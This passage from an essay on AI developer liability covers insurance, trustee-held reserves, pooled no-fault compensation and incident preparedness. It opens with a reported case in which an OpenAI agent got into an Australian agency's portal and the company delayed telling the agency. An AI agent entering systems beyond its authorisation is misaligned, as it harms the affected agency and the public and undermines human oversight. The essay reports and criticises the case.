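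The Australian agency was also slow. It didn't notice the email until the next afternoon, and it took the portal offline on 15 September. But if OpenAI had written on 12 August and the agency had responded at the same speed, it would have closed the portal about a month earlier. During that month, anyone else who found the same weakness could have used it.

OpenAI might be excused for its silence before August if its monitoring was good enough and it really didn't know, but it can't use that excuse for the following month. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October and said the company's response "was not good enough", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

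Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports Kwon's explanation that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. OpenAI could have sent a short message saying that its agent had got into the portal and that details would follow, although wanting more facts first is natural and a false alarm can waste people's time. Kwon said the company had learned that it was "better to inform even with partial information".

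Some of what OpenAI did counts in its favour. Kwon agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach if the company hadn't reported it. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and says it is spending more than $500,000 a day using its models to help review old records. It told the inquiry that it would welcome a law requiring companies to report such incidents.

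### What has to be arranged beforehand

B can't compensate anyone after a catastrophe if his company is bankrupt. Kierans and colleagues argue that people should discuss liability for harms an industry couldn't afford when the risks become visible, before any harm occurs. In most places, drivers have to buy insurance even if they are sure they will never crash, because other people would suffer if they were wrong. The same reason applies to a developer who sincerely expects no catastrophe, though he will see little point in paying for one.

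An insurer also provides a second opinion on the risk. If the cheapest cover for $10 billion of damage costs $20 million a year, insurers probably put the chance of a full claim at no more than about 0.2 per cent a year. If nobody will sell the cover at any price, a developer who thinks the risk is zero should find out why. Kierans and colleagues cite nuclear security research which found that good records of a company's risk management can make insurance easier to get.

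A company could also put part of its revenue into a reserve. An independent trustee should hold the money, so that the company can't spend it in a bad year and its other creditors can't take it in a bankruptcy.

Another possibility is a pool that all AI developers pay into. Keating's *Strict Liability and the Mitigation of Moral Luck* cites a 1970 American government study which found that a "good" driver in Washington made at least nine errors in five minutes of driving. Since nearly everyone makes such errors, luck partly determines who hurts somebody. INCET's *Tort liability without taking responsibility*, a summary of an article by Maciej Juzaszek, says people who think luck shouldn't affect responsibility would probably find a no-fault compensation scheme fairer than ordinary lawsuits.

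Suppose that 100 companies each have an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that does $100 billion of damage. If each paid $1 billion into a pool, the pool could pay for one catastrophe. But there would be about a 26 per cent chance of two or more catastrophes, so the companies would need to pay in more than $1 billion each or have a government guarantee. A disaster that killed about eight million people would exhaust any pool they could realistically afford.

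New Zealand already has a no-fault scheme for people injured in accidents. In *Tort Liability and Taking Responsibility*, Enoch (2014) asks whether anything would be missing if a pool like this paid all the victims. He tentatively answers that "the tortfeasor taking responsibility for her actions" would be missing, as quoted in a review on the legal scholarship site Jotwell. (A tortfeasor is someone who commits a civil wrong.) The reviewer points out that lawsuits can't guarantee this either, because many defendants fight them to the end. B could take responsibility under either system, because he could still apologise, explain his mistake and help repair the damage after a pool had paid.

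He would also need to prepare for that before the release. He should make sure that somebody can switch the system off at any hour, that copies of the records exist outside the company, and that several people know how to read them in case he is killed. He should also have the direct phone number of an official in each country where people use the system, because an email may go unread for too long. OpenAI's email about Medicare sat in a public inbox for almost 36 hours before anyone read it.
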